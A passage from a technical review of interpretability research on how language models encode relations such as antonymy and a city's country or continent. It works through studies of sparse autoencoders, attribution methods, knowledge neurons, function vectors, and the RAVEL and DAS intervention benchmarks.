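| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Generally the better Matryoshka design on activity; parents often have an active child |
| H-SAE, built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 | Parents and children active together by design, but the child is almost never more specific |
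| MP-SAE, one feature chosen at a time | 0 | 0 | No links to score |

The two Matryoshka designs reconstruct a picture several times under different limits. One uses the first 96 features, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The other keeps the whole dictionary but allows 64 active features, then 128, and so on. Both make it harder for a more specific feature to take over its parent's role completely. They reduced hard absorption somewhat, but soft absorption remained. The average correlation between parent and child activations was above zero for every design that had links, but each design also had many parents whose activation fell as their children's rose. The main trends were the same for DINOv2.

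H-SAE shows that features can be linked as parent and child without any clear relation in meaning. Its architecture assigns 16 children to each of 361 parents, but many of the children respond to pictures with nothing recognisable in common. One parent was active on kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either.

In the deep hierarchy of the nested-sparsity design, features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second but hardly any more after that. About 1,700 of its features on CLIP were each active together with a sibling on more than half of the pictures that activated either of the two. Grandien and colleagues consider these features potentially redundant, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-copies rather than narrower concepts.

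The empty result for MP-SAE depends on how the researchers looked for links. When they instead linked features by a variant of cosine similarity, they got a hierarchy of about 504 features. But the parent was active on only 12% of the pictures that activated its child, and the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of the links. Cosine-based links also had worse activation behaviour than links based on shared activity in the other designs.

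Individual groups in the nested-sparsity design show details that the scores don't measure. One parent feature covered birds, and below it a chicken feature divided into hens, roosters and eggs. The hierarchy links all three to chickens in the same way, although hens and roosters are kinds of chicken and eggs are not. The bird group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another parent, "pool", had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute that group to CLIP's training on captions, which brings visually different things together when they share a word.

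## What does feature attribution say about a relation?

The arrangement of sparse features doesn't show what the model does with them. Feature attribution takes a score that the model has produced and divides it among the words, neurons or features that contributed to it. The result explains only the score that the researchers chose. If that score measures how similar two sentences are, attribution explains their similarity. To learn about antonymy, researchers need a score that depends on whether two words are opposites.

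### Choosing a score

Integrated gradients multiplies each input's distance from a neutral baseline by the average gradient of the score F along the way. A small example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows why the gradient at the input alone isn't enough. Let F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

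For relations, the choice of F matters at least as much as the formula. Suppose a model reads "the opposite of hot is" and scores possible next words. In this invented example, only two words get any credit:

| Word in the prompt | Credit for the score of "cold" | Credit for the score of "warm" | Credit for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| hot | 4 | 4 | 0 |

"Hot" gets most of the credit for "cold", but it raises the score of "warm" just as much, because both answers are about temperature. The last column gives the credit for the difference between the two scores. Because integrated gradients is linear, this is the difference between the other two columns. Only the word "opposite" favours "cold" over "warm" here. A study that attributes only the score of "cold" mixes antonymy with general similarity, much as a probe does if its only negative examples are random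 pairs.

There is also more than one reasonable way to divide the joint effect of two words. If F is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. *Axiomatic Attribution* acknowledges that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective, but claims that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

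### Why similarity needs pairs of words

An embedding model can compare two sentences x and y by the dot product of their vectors, f(x)·f(y). A word's effect on this score depends on the words in the other sentence, so feature attribution should assign credit to pairs of words, one from each sentence.

Take "hot soup" and "cold soup", and suppose the model simply adds up the vectors of the words. With the earlier invented vectors hot = (3, 1, 0) and cold = (3, −1, 0), and with soup = (1, 0, 2), the sentence vectors are (4, 1, 2) and (4, −1, 2). Their dot product is 16 − 1 + 4 = 19, which splits into four parts:

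| | cold | soup |
|---|---|---|
| **hot** | 8 | 3 |
| **soup** | 3 | 5 |

Attribution to the first sentence alone would give "hot" 11 points and "soup" 8, without showing that most of the credit for "hot" comes from its match with "cold".

The full table still doesn't show that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, since "scalding soup" would produce the same 8 in that cell. Attribution methods can compute a separate credit for each coordinate, which would reveal the difference. But a real model has hundreds of coordinates per word, most without a clear meaning, so researchers add up the credits to get a readable table.

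### What carries the score in real similarity models

Real models transform their inputs in many layers, so the dot product doesn't split up so easily. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method called BiLRP for this case. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides each unit's credit among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. BiLRP does this for every number m in the final vector, once for each input, and combines the results:

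credit of the pair (i, j) = Σₘ Rᵢₘ(x) × Rⱼₘ(y)

Here Rᵢₘ(x) is the credit that part i of x receives for the m-th number.

To check BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matching digits in two sequences of six. The correct explanation is the list of matches, and BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods did. One of these, which only multiplied the input values together, didn't separate matching from non-matching digits at all.

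The score in this test counts instances of a relation, "is the same digit as", so explaining the score also reveals the relation. Explanations of general similarity were often surprising. For VGG-16, a network trained to classify images, BiLRP attributed part of the similarity between two pictures to a match between a horse's muzzle and a sheep's head. In a football video, it attributed part of the similarity between frames to a corner flag behind the player.

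Eberle and colleagues also compared two similarity models on scanned astronomical tables from early textbooks. They had designed one model to detect pairs of neighbouring digits, and BiLRP showed that this model matched the same numbers in both tables. The other, VGG-16, didn't distinguish the digits, and part of its score came from the tables' borders. They based this comparison on a single pair of tables.

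For text, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to two inputs. If a and b are the inputs and r is a neutral reference, the credit for coordinates i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r)ⱼ

where each J averages the model's Jacobian along the line from the reference to the input. The credits add up to the similarity score, provided that the reference has a score of zero with every sentence. To ensure this, Möller and colleagues shifted all the vectors and replaced cosine with the dot product, which meant fine-tuning the models again. For the best model, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9. The method therefore explains an adjusted model, not the one that people normally use.

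Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Their sum can exceed the score because other token pairs have negative credit. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% required including at least 78% of the token pairs. So a short list of the strongest matches, which mostly involve nouns and verbs, can be a misleading explanation of any particular score.

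In one of Möller and colleagues' two examples involving negation or a reversal of meaning, the model gives two sentences about coffee a similarity of 0.82, and the attributions link "not ... good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. They consider this correct. But "good" and "bad" probably have similar vectors anyway, so the link might be just as strong without "not". Removing "not" and repeating the attribution would show whether the model takes the negation into account.

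In the other example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and gets negative credit, as it should. The negative credit appears in attributions to intermediate layers, where many credits are negative (38% at layer 11), but not in attributions to the final representation, where 95% are positive, so the choice of layer can hide a mismatch.

Two examples aren't enough to show how these models treat opposites in general. More broadly, Möller and colleagues say their method can explain which pairs matter to a prediction, but not why.

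According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), both methods multiply two matrices of sensitivities, one for each input, but compute the matrices differently. The survey also reports that Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to text models in 2024. Both methods still explain similarity, so a better way of computing the matrices won't by itself separate synonyms from antonyms.

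### Neurons behind a single fact

Inside a language model, researchers can choose a score closer to a relation, such as the probability of the right answer to a question about it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this for BERT. They studied its feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and called their internal units neurons. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, the procedure is:

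1. Write the fact in several ways with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. Move each neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps, and use integrated gradients to compute its credit for the probability of "Dublin".
3. Keep the neurons whose credit is above 20% of the highest.
4. Discard those that appear for only some of the wordings, so that between two and five neurons per fact remain on average.

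Dai and colleagues applied this to 27,738 facts from 34 relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by 1.5%.

The neurons matter to the fact, but the probability of "Dublin" depends on the country and how common the word is, as well as the relation. Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. The shared neurons could represent the relation, but they could also represent the sentence patterns common to all facts with that relation, or the type of answer, such as a city.

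The texts that activate the neurons are some evidence that the neurons respond to the relation. The Dublin neurons were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital of Ireland, with an average activation of about 6, compared with 1.27 on a sentence that calls it an iconic destination in Ireland. All of these sentences contain both names, so the neurons respond to more than the names, although the paper gives only a few such examples.

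Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each one, they removed the 20 neurons that appeared for the most facts and measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly 1 divided by the typical probability of the right answer, so higher values mean the model does worse.

| Erased relation | Before | After | Change for all other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
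| Country of citizenship | 28 | 38 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage is much greater for the erased relation than for the others, which looks selective. But BERT gave the right birthplace a typical probability of only about 1 in 1,450 before the erasure, so there was little knowledge to erase. The last column also averages over all the other relations, so it could hide damage to a similar one, such as citizenship when places of birth are erased.

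In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method finds anything specific to facts by applying it to grammar. They used sentences in which BERT has to choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those", and the method worked just as well. The same neuron appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and another neuron appeared for most combinations with "this" or "that".

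Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words occur together, not grammatical number itself. A neuron for "capital of" might likewise reflect the words that usually surround capitals.

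The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points in the four sets of sentences for which Niu and colleagues give results. They cite earlier tests on facts in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time. A large relative change in a probability can therefore leave the answer unchanged.

Niu and colleagues found that ROME, an editing method that changes a model's weights, can change a fact in one direction without changing it in the reverse. After an edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

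### Neurons for a whole relation

Another way to find neurons for a relation is to select them by the relation itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this without using gradients for 12 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They ranked neurons by how well their average activation separated questions about one relation from questions about the others. They treated the top 3,000 as the relation's neurons, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model's feed-forward modules.

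They then set these neurons to zero and asked 50 questions per relation about subjects they hadn't used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell notably for most relations, whereas removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. For some relations, removing far fewer neurons was enough to lower accuracy. Removing just 50 lowered accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after they removed 50,000.

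Liu and colleagues argue that the drop must come from the relation itself, because the old and new questions had no subjects in common. But the questions also shared their wording, such as "The CEO of ... is?", so removing neurons that respond to this phrase would also cause a drop. In another experiment, the researchers translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Removing the neurons they had found with English questions lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages too. English wording alone can't explain that, although neurons that respond to the general topic of companies could.

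The neurons for different relations overlapped. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 11, but the sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053, and those for occupation and position in a sport shared 297. The father and mother relations are a special case because they had many of the same subjects. Other relations with the same type of subject or answer, such as a company's CEO and its headquarters, also often overlapped.

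Overlap was a poor guide to what happened when the researchers removed one relation's neurons and tested another relation:

| Neurons removed | Relation tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person's father | Person's mother | Lower |
| Person's sport | Position in the sport | Much lower in both models, but not the other way round |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | Lower in both models |
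| Company's CEO | Company's headquarters | Slightly higher in both models |
| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | Higher in the 7B model, lower in the 13B model |

The effect of sport on position makes sense if the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position. The effect of constellations on continents is harder to explain, but Liu and colleagues suggest both relations involve location. With 50 questions per relation, each answer counts for two percentage points, so the small improvements could be due to chance.

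A relation's neurons also seem to work together. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 questions correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. Removing only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000 changed 25 of these answers. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that some groups of neurons matter more to one relation than to most others, but not that any group serves one relation alone.

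### An operation that applies to any word

A relation such as "opposite of" should work like an operation that the model can apply to different words. Researchers have tried to capture such operations with function vectors, which they compute from the model's activity on prompts with several worked examples, such as pairs of opposites. They then add the vector to the hidden state on a new prompt without examples and check whether the model still gives the opposite.

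*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that one function vector for antonyms works in both directions. A single word offset, which moves one word to another, can't turn "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" back into "hot". The function vector changes what the later layers compute, and that computation depends on the word.

Function vectors work well for several of the relations discussed so far. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), they produced the right answer in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model 96% of the time for antonyms, 100% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms. In the base version of Mistral, they did so 88% of the time for antonyms and 84% for hypernyms, but only 48% for capitals. Synonyms may score lower partly because a word often has several, which makes the right answer harder to define. These figures measure whether each vector produces its own relation.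 Showing that the synonym vector never produces antonyms would require a separate test.

Particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, may do some of the computation. A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, describes heads in models of various sizes that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". The author found them by analysing the matrix that each head applies to the information it moves. Like the linear decoder for antonyms in GPT-J, such a matrix can shift different inputs by different offsets. In the invented example, multiplying the second coordinate by −1 turns (3, 1, 0) into (3, −1, 0) and back.

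### Exchanging "opposite" for "synonym"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate an operation from the word it applies to. It uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 made by Anthropic, which also conducted the study. The researchers first built a replacement model in which 30 million sparse features stand in for the feed-forward neurons. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer. The researchers then removed minor contributors, grouped features with related meanings, and tested the graph by changing those groups in the original model.

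In one example of the relation between a state and its capital, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph has one group of features for Texas and another for producing the name of a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the second group but left the Texas features largely unchanged, while suppressing the features for Dallas did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", applying the same relation to a different state.

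*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studies antonyms using the prompt "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. According to a blog review of the paper, the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the features for "small" with those for "hot", and the features for one language with those for another, in separate tests. Each replacement had the intended effect. The synonym features needed about four times their usual activation, and this figure was similar in all three languages.

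This is a stricter test of a relation than most others in this section, because synonyms and antonyms of "small" are all words about size, so features for that general topic couldn't turn one answer into the other. The similar threshold in each language also suggests that the model uses the same features for all three. But four times the usual activation takes the model outside its normal range, and the features may carry only part of what makes the model give an opposite. One example is also not enough to establish whether the "antonym" features work for most adjectives, or whether suppressing them would leave unrelated tasks intact.

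Other models seem to share features across languages too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found consistent internal circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers changed the output language.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and regard effects on the original model's output as the best evidence. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information about "small" contributed to the answer "big", but not why the model attended to that word.

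## Can one attribute be changed without changing the others?

When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, they checked that the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. To show that they had isolated one fact, they would also need to check that unrelated answers stayed the same. Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL to measure both. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

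Researchers take the part of Tokyo's hidden state that seems to hold the continent and copy it into the hidden state for Paris. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language.

RAVEL turns the answers into three scores:

- Cause is the share of questions about the chosen attribute that the model answers with the second entity's value, here "Asia".
- Isolation is the share of questions about the other attributes that it still answers with the first entity's value, such as "French". It is an average over those attributes.
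- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation.

If two cities differ on every attribute, copying the entire hidden state from one to the other should change every answer, which gives a Cause score of 1 and an Isolation score of 0. Copying nothing gives a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 1. Both have a Disentangle score of 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is no evidence that a method has isolated anything. The exact baseline depends on the data. It is higher if both cities are in Asia, because copying nothing still produces the expected continent, and lower if the model gets some questions wrong.

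### How the methods choose what to copy

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. Each one copies part of the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, but they select that part differently:

- With principal component analysis, a classifier picks the components, or directions of variation, that best predict the attribute.
- A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features replaces the components, and a classifier picks the features in the same way.
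- An adversarial linear probe looks for a subspace, a set of directions, whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute.
- A binary mask has one switch for each neuron, meaning each number in the hidden state. Training sets the switches so that copying the selected neurons changes the model's answer.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, also learns from the model's answers, but it can select any directions instead of individual neurons.

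If h₁ is the hidden state for Paris and h₂ the one for Tokyo, DAS computes

h′ = h₁ + WᵀW(h₂ − h₁)

where the rows of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by WᵀW keeps only the part of the difference that lies along these directions, so everything else about Paris stays as it was. Training runs the model with h′, compares its answer with "Asia" and adjusts W, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

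Editing a hidden state along a direction can change one attribute alone even when replacing a single neuron's value cannot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the model computes the continent from their sum and the language from their difference. Paris is (2, 0) and Tokyo is (−2, 0). Replacing Paris's first number with Tokyo's gives (−2, 0), which changes both answers, while replacing the second changes neither. But replacing Paris's component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with Tokyo's gives (0, −2). The sum is now −2, as for Tokyo, and the difference is still 2, as for Paris, so only the continent changes.

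Ordinary DAS training optimises only for Cause, so it can change other attributes without penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which also trains on questions about the other attributes and penalises any change in the answers. They added a multi-task version of the binary mask too.

### Scores on Llama 2 7B

The scores in the table are percentages. Cause and Isolation are averages over the five types of entity, for entities that were not in the training data. The last column is for entities that were in the training data but appear in new wordings.

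| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 53 | 26 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29 | 68 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 38 | 59 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | 43 | 61 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Binary mask, multi-task | 47 | 61 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 48 | 65 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 32 | 88 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

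Llama 2 answered about 95% of these questions correctly before any swap, so copying nothing would score at least about 48. The sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored close to that baseline, and principal components did worse. Copying the entire hidden state scored 40.5 on new entities.

Multi-task DAS has the best overall score, but it changed the intended attribute of a new entity only about a third of the time. It scored 23 points higher than plain DAS on Isolation but 15 points lower on Cause. Its overall score is higher because the two are weighted equally, but someone who wanted to change the attribute might prefer plain DAS.

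At layer 7, a linear classifier predicted the continent of new cities with 96% accuracy, but copying the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer about the continent only 21% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the layers differ, but a direction that predicts an attribute evidently need not be one that the model uses.

Cities were the most successful type of entity for multi-task DAS. Each cell gives Cause and then Isolation for new cities.

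| Attribute | DAS | DAS, multi-task |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86, 67 | 69, 92 |
| Country | 84, 30 | 66, 83 |
| Language | 74, 36 | 52, 86 |
| Latitude | 63, 53 | 48, 91 |
| Longitude | 57, 50 | 46, 93 |
| Timezone | 74, 71 | 62, 93 |

The isolation score is an average over five other attributes, so a swap that always changed one of them and never changed the rest would still score 80. The country swap could therefore score 83 even if it changed the language most of the time. Huang and colleagues' detailed results confirm that country and language remain hard to separate even with multi-task training, as do latitude and longitude, though language and continent separate well.

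The same pairs of attributes stayed entangled under every method that used labels, which suggests that the entanglement comes from the model rather than from how any one method was trained. This also fits the earlier finding that linear decoders for several relations share information about countries. But some entanglement comes from the form of the answers. Timezone names such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent, and with plain DAS, copying the continent changed the timezone 62% of the time.

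The language attribute was particularly hard to change with new wordings. Multi-task DAS still scored 90 on Isolation but only 20 on Cause, so it usually failed to change the language as intended.

The failure is clearer for verbs. For the past tense of new verbs, plain DAS scored 92 on Cause and 12 on Isolation. Multi-task training raised Isolation to 88 but lowered Cause to 1. The past tense and the third-person form, such as "sealed" and "seals", both depend on how the verb is spelled, so the model may have no part that holds one without the other. The average Disentangle score for verbs was 49.5, which compares well with the other methods but is about the score for copying nothing.

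### When one attribute entails another

If researchers change the country in a model's representation of Paris from France to Japan, the RAVEL benchmark counts "Europe" as the right continent and "Asia" as an error, even though every city in Japan is in Asia. This scoring is fair if the model recalls the continent separately from the country. But if the model infers the continent from the country, it could answer "Asia" even when researchers have changed only the country.

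If the network stores the continent separately from the country, changing the country to one in Asia should leave the answer "Europe" in place. If the network works out the continent from the country, the answer should become "Asia", and a method that had found exactly the part that holds the country would get a lower Isolation score. A perfect score would then suggest that the method had found something other than that part. Huang and colleagues note that benchmarks for editing facts, such as RippleEdits, take entailment into account, so they would presumably treat "Asia" as the right answer.

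Isolation is well defined only under an assumption about which attributes the model derives from others. Researchers could state that assumption in advance and score the results under both versions of it. They could also swap only cities on the same continent, since changing France to Spain should leave "Europe" unchanged whether or not the model derives the continent from the country.

An answer of "Asia" doesn't prove that the model derived the continent from the country either, since a swap that copies too much would also produce that answer. Such a swap should also change facts that the country doesn't determine, such as the city's exact latitude.

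Isolation also depends on the layer. With multi-task DAS, Isolation for country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A model might derive several facts from a city's name in its early layers and represent them separately by the middle ones. If so, the country could determine the continent at one layer but have no influence on it at a later one.

### From GPT-2 to newer models

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested this with 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 correctly identified. They evaluated four publicly available autoencoders, using a trained mask to select which features to copy. In the two layers reported in detail, DAS had Disentangle scores of 94 to 96, and a mask over ordinary neurons scored 71 to 73. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 70 to 73, and the other three scored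 between 39 and 64.

The DAS result suggests that GPT-2 represents a city's country and continent in separate directions, since DAS could change either one without changing the other. But the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, so the directions may work only for those cities.

The neuron scores may also be weak evidence that neurons separate country from continent. To change the country in layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons. The country changed as intended 96% of the time, but the continent stayed the same only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask copied 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same 97% of the time, and the continent was right 48% of the time. Copying every neuron to change the country and none to change the continent would give almost the same numbers if slightly under half of the pairs came from the same continent. An autoencoder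 that matches the neurons' scores may therefore have done no better than these trivial strategies.

Poor reconstruction partly explains why the autoencoders scored poorly. For one autoencoder, replacing the hidden state in layer 1 with its reconstruction removed nearly all of GPT-2's knowledge of these cities before any swap. In layer 5, the same autoencoder preserved most of that knowledge but still scored well below the neurons.

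Newer autoencoder studies often run a version of RAVEL through SAEBench, a collection of tests from 2025. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses it on models with some of their weights removed. In the RAVEL procedure that *AbsTopK* (2025) describes, researchers keep the facts that the model reliably knows, use probes to pick the features for each attribute, and average the Cause and Isolation scores. A good score also needs a baseline for comparison, since the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues kept near a random start were as good as normal ones at changing one attribute. *C²R* (2026) added a training penalty that reduced feature splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL scores were about the same as those of ordinary autoencoders.

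Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). They concluded that DAS was the best method for locating a variable inside a model and that sparse features were no better than neurons. Half of the questions in MIB's RAVEL test concern the changed attribute and half concern other attributes, so the share of right answers is much like a Disentangle score.

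Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a baseline that copies a random subspace and a new method, PSI. Like DAS, PSI trains a subspace, but its targets come from the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers. The table shows each method's score at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the researchers copy | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
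| A random subspace | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| The whole hidden state | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Sparse features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| PSI subspace | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The two uninformative strategies have nearly equal scores, as expected from the arithmetic at the start. The baseline is highest for continents because cities share a continent more often than a country or a language. Sparse features scored 10 points above this baseline for continents, 6 above for countries and no higher for languages. DAS scored 21, 13 and 13 points above it. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS again scored highest, at 85, 67 and 70, compared with 72, 56 and 59 for sparse features.

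DAS did much better on another of the benchmark's tasks, separating the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question from its letter. At its best layer in Llama, DAS located the position with 91% accuracy, compared with 33% for a random subspace. The modest RAVEL scores therefore don't reflect a general weakness of DAS. Facts about one city seem harder to separate than the steps of a simple procedure.

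Other recent work has brought unsupervised methods closer to supervised ones and improved the best supervised results. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses the local shape of the space of hidden states instead of one set of directions for the whole space. On the same benchmark, it consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. *HyperDAS*, a supervised method by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), trains a second network to choose tokens and directions from a description such as "the country of a city". On Llama 3 8B, its Disentangle score averaged 84.7 over the five types of entity, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For cities, Cause rose from 56 to 71 and Isolation from 78 to 94.

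The balance between the Cause and Isolation scores depends partly on how often researchers sample questions about each attribute during training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B, and it samples questions about the language five times as often as questions about the other attributes.

### Does the search find the attribute or create it?

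DAS and its successors search for any change that produces the desired answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can return a subspace that changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Another invented hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every city, but if it were −1, later layers would push the answer towards "Asia". The model normally gets the continent from somewhere else. Paris is (1, 0) and Tokyo is (−1, 0).

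| What the researchers copy from Tokyo | Paris becomes | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (−1, 0) | None |
| The second number | (1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | None |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Changes to "Asia" |

The direction combines a number that varies with the continent but has no effect with a number that has an effect but never varies. Copying along it creates a state that no city produces. The direction would still get a high Cause score, and a high Isolation score because it doesn't change the language. Testing on new cities wouldn't expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues show that this can also happen with subspaces of more than one dimension.

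A subspace that has more effect than the whole hidden state is a warning sign, as in the last two rows. For new cities in Llama 2, plain DAS had a Cause score of 73, while copying principal components scored 42, even though the components often covered a large part of the hidden state. DAS could be relying partly on an artificial route, or copying so much at once could be disrupting the model's answer.

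Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop DAS, replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most people would consider correct. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their subspaces. A direction learned in thousands of dimensions will almost always include some component that later layers ignore, so finding one doesn't discredit the direction. It is more useful to measure how much of the effect remains after removing that component.

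Sun and colleagues designed HyperDAS with this concern in mind, because a more powerful search has more ways to score well without locating the target attribute. When a question is about any other attribute, the right answer is always the original one. The second network could therefore have learned to check which attribute the question was about and swap only when it matched the target. This would have produced excellent scores, so they hid that part of the prompt from the network.

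They also found that different training settings could all reach a Disentangle score of about 94. One of these versions mixed together all the hidden states of the second text and failed completely once it had to copy from single tokens, so a high score did not guarantee a sensible intervention.

The final version usually reads the attribute from the last token of one city's name but writes it to the second-to-last token of the other's. This is odd because, if the model stores an attribute in one place, researchers should be able to read and write it there. When Sun and colleagues required the network to treat both texts alike, its score fell from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS, so most of its improvement over multi-task DAS depended on this asymmetry.

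A subspace can also matter more in one setting than in another. Muratore and Mathis used questions with lettered options to train subspaces for the position of the correct option, then tested them on questions with numbered options. Copying a subspace's values from a numbered question into a lettered one worked 92 to 96% of the time. Copying values into a numbered question worked only 45 to 49% of the time, although the model answered 95% of the numbered questions correctly. The model evidently uses something besides that subspace when the options are numbered.

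All these methods select directions, which limits what the search can construct. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test is meaningless without such limits, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can make almost any account fit almost any network. Suppose every city has a distinct hidden state. A flexible enough map could identify the city from that state, look up its continent, and put the continent in one slot and everything else in another. After a swap, it could convert the new combination back into a hidden state that produces the desired answers. The map would then separate continent from the other attributes even if the model did not.

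Muratore and Mathis cite this argument as a reason to use only linear maps. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a linear method will miss an attribute that the model stores in a nonlinear form. A low score from DAS may therefore mean that two attributes are inseparable, or only that no set of directions separates them.
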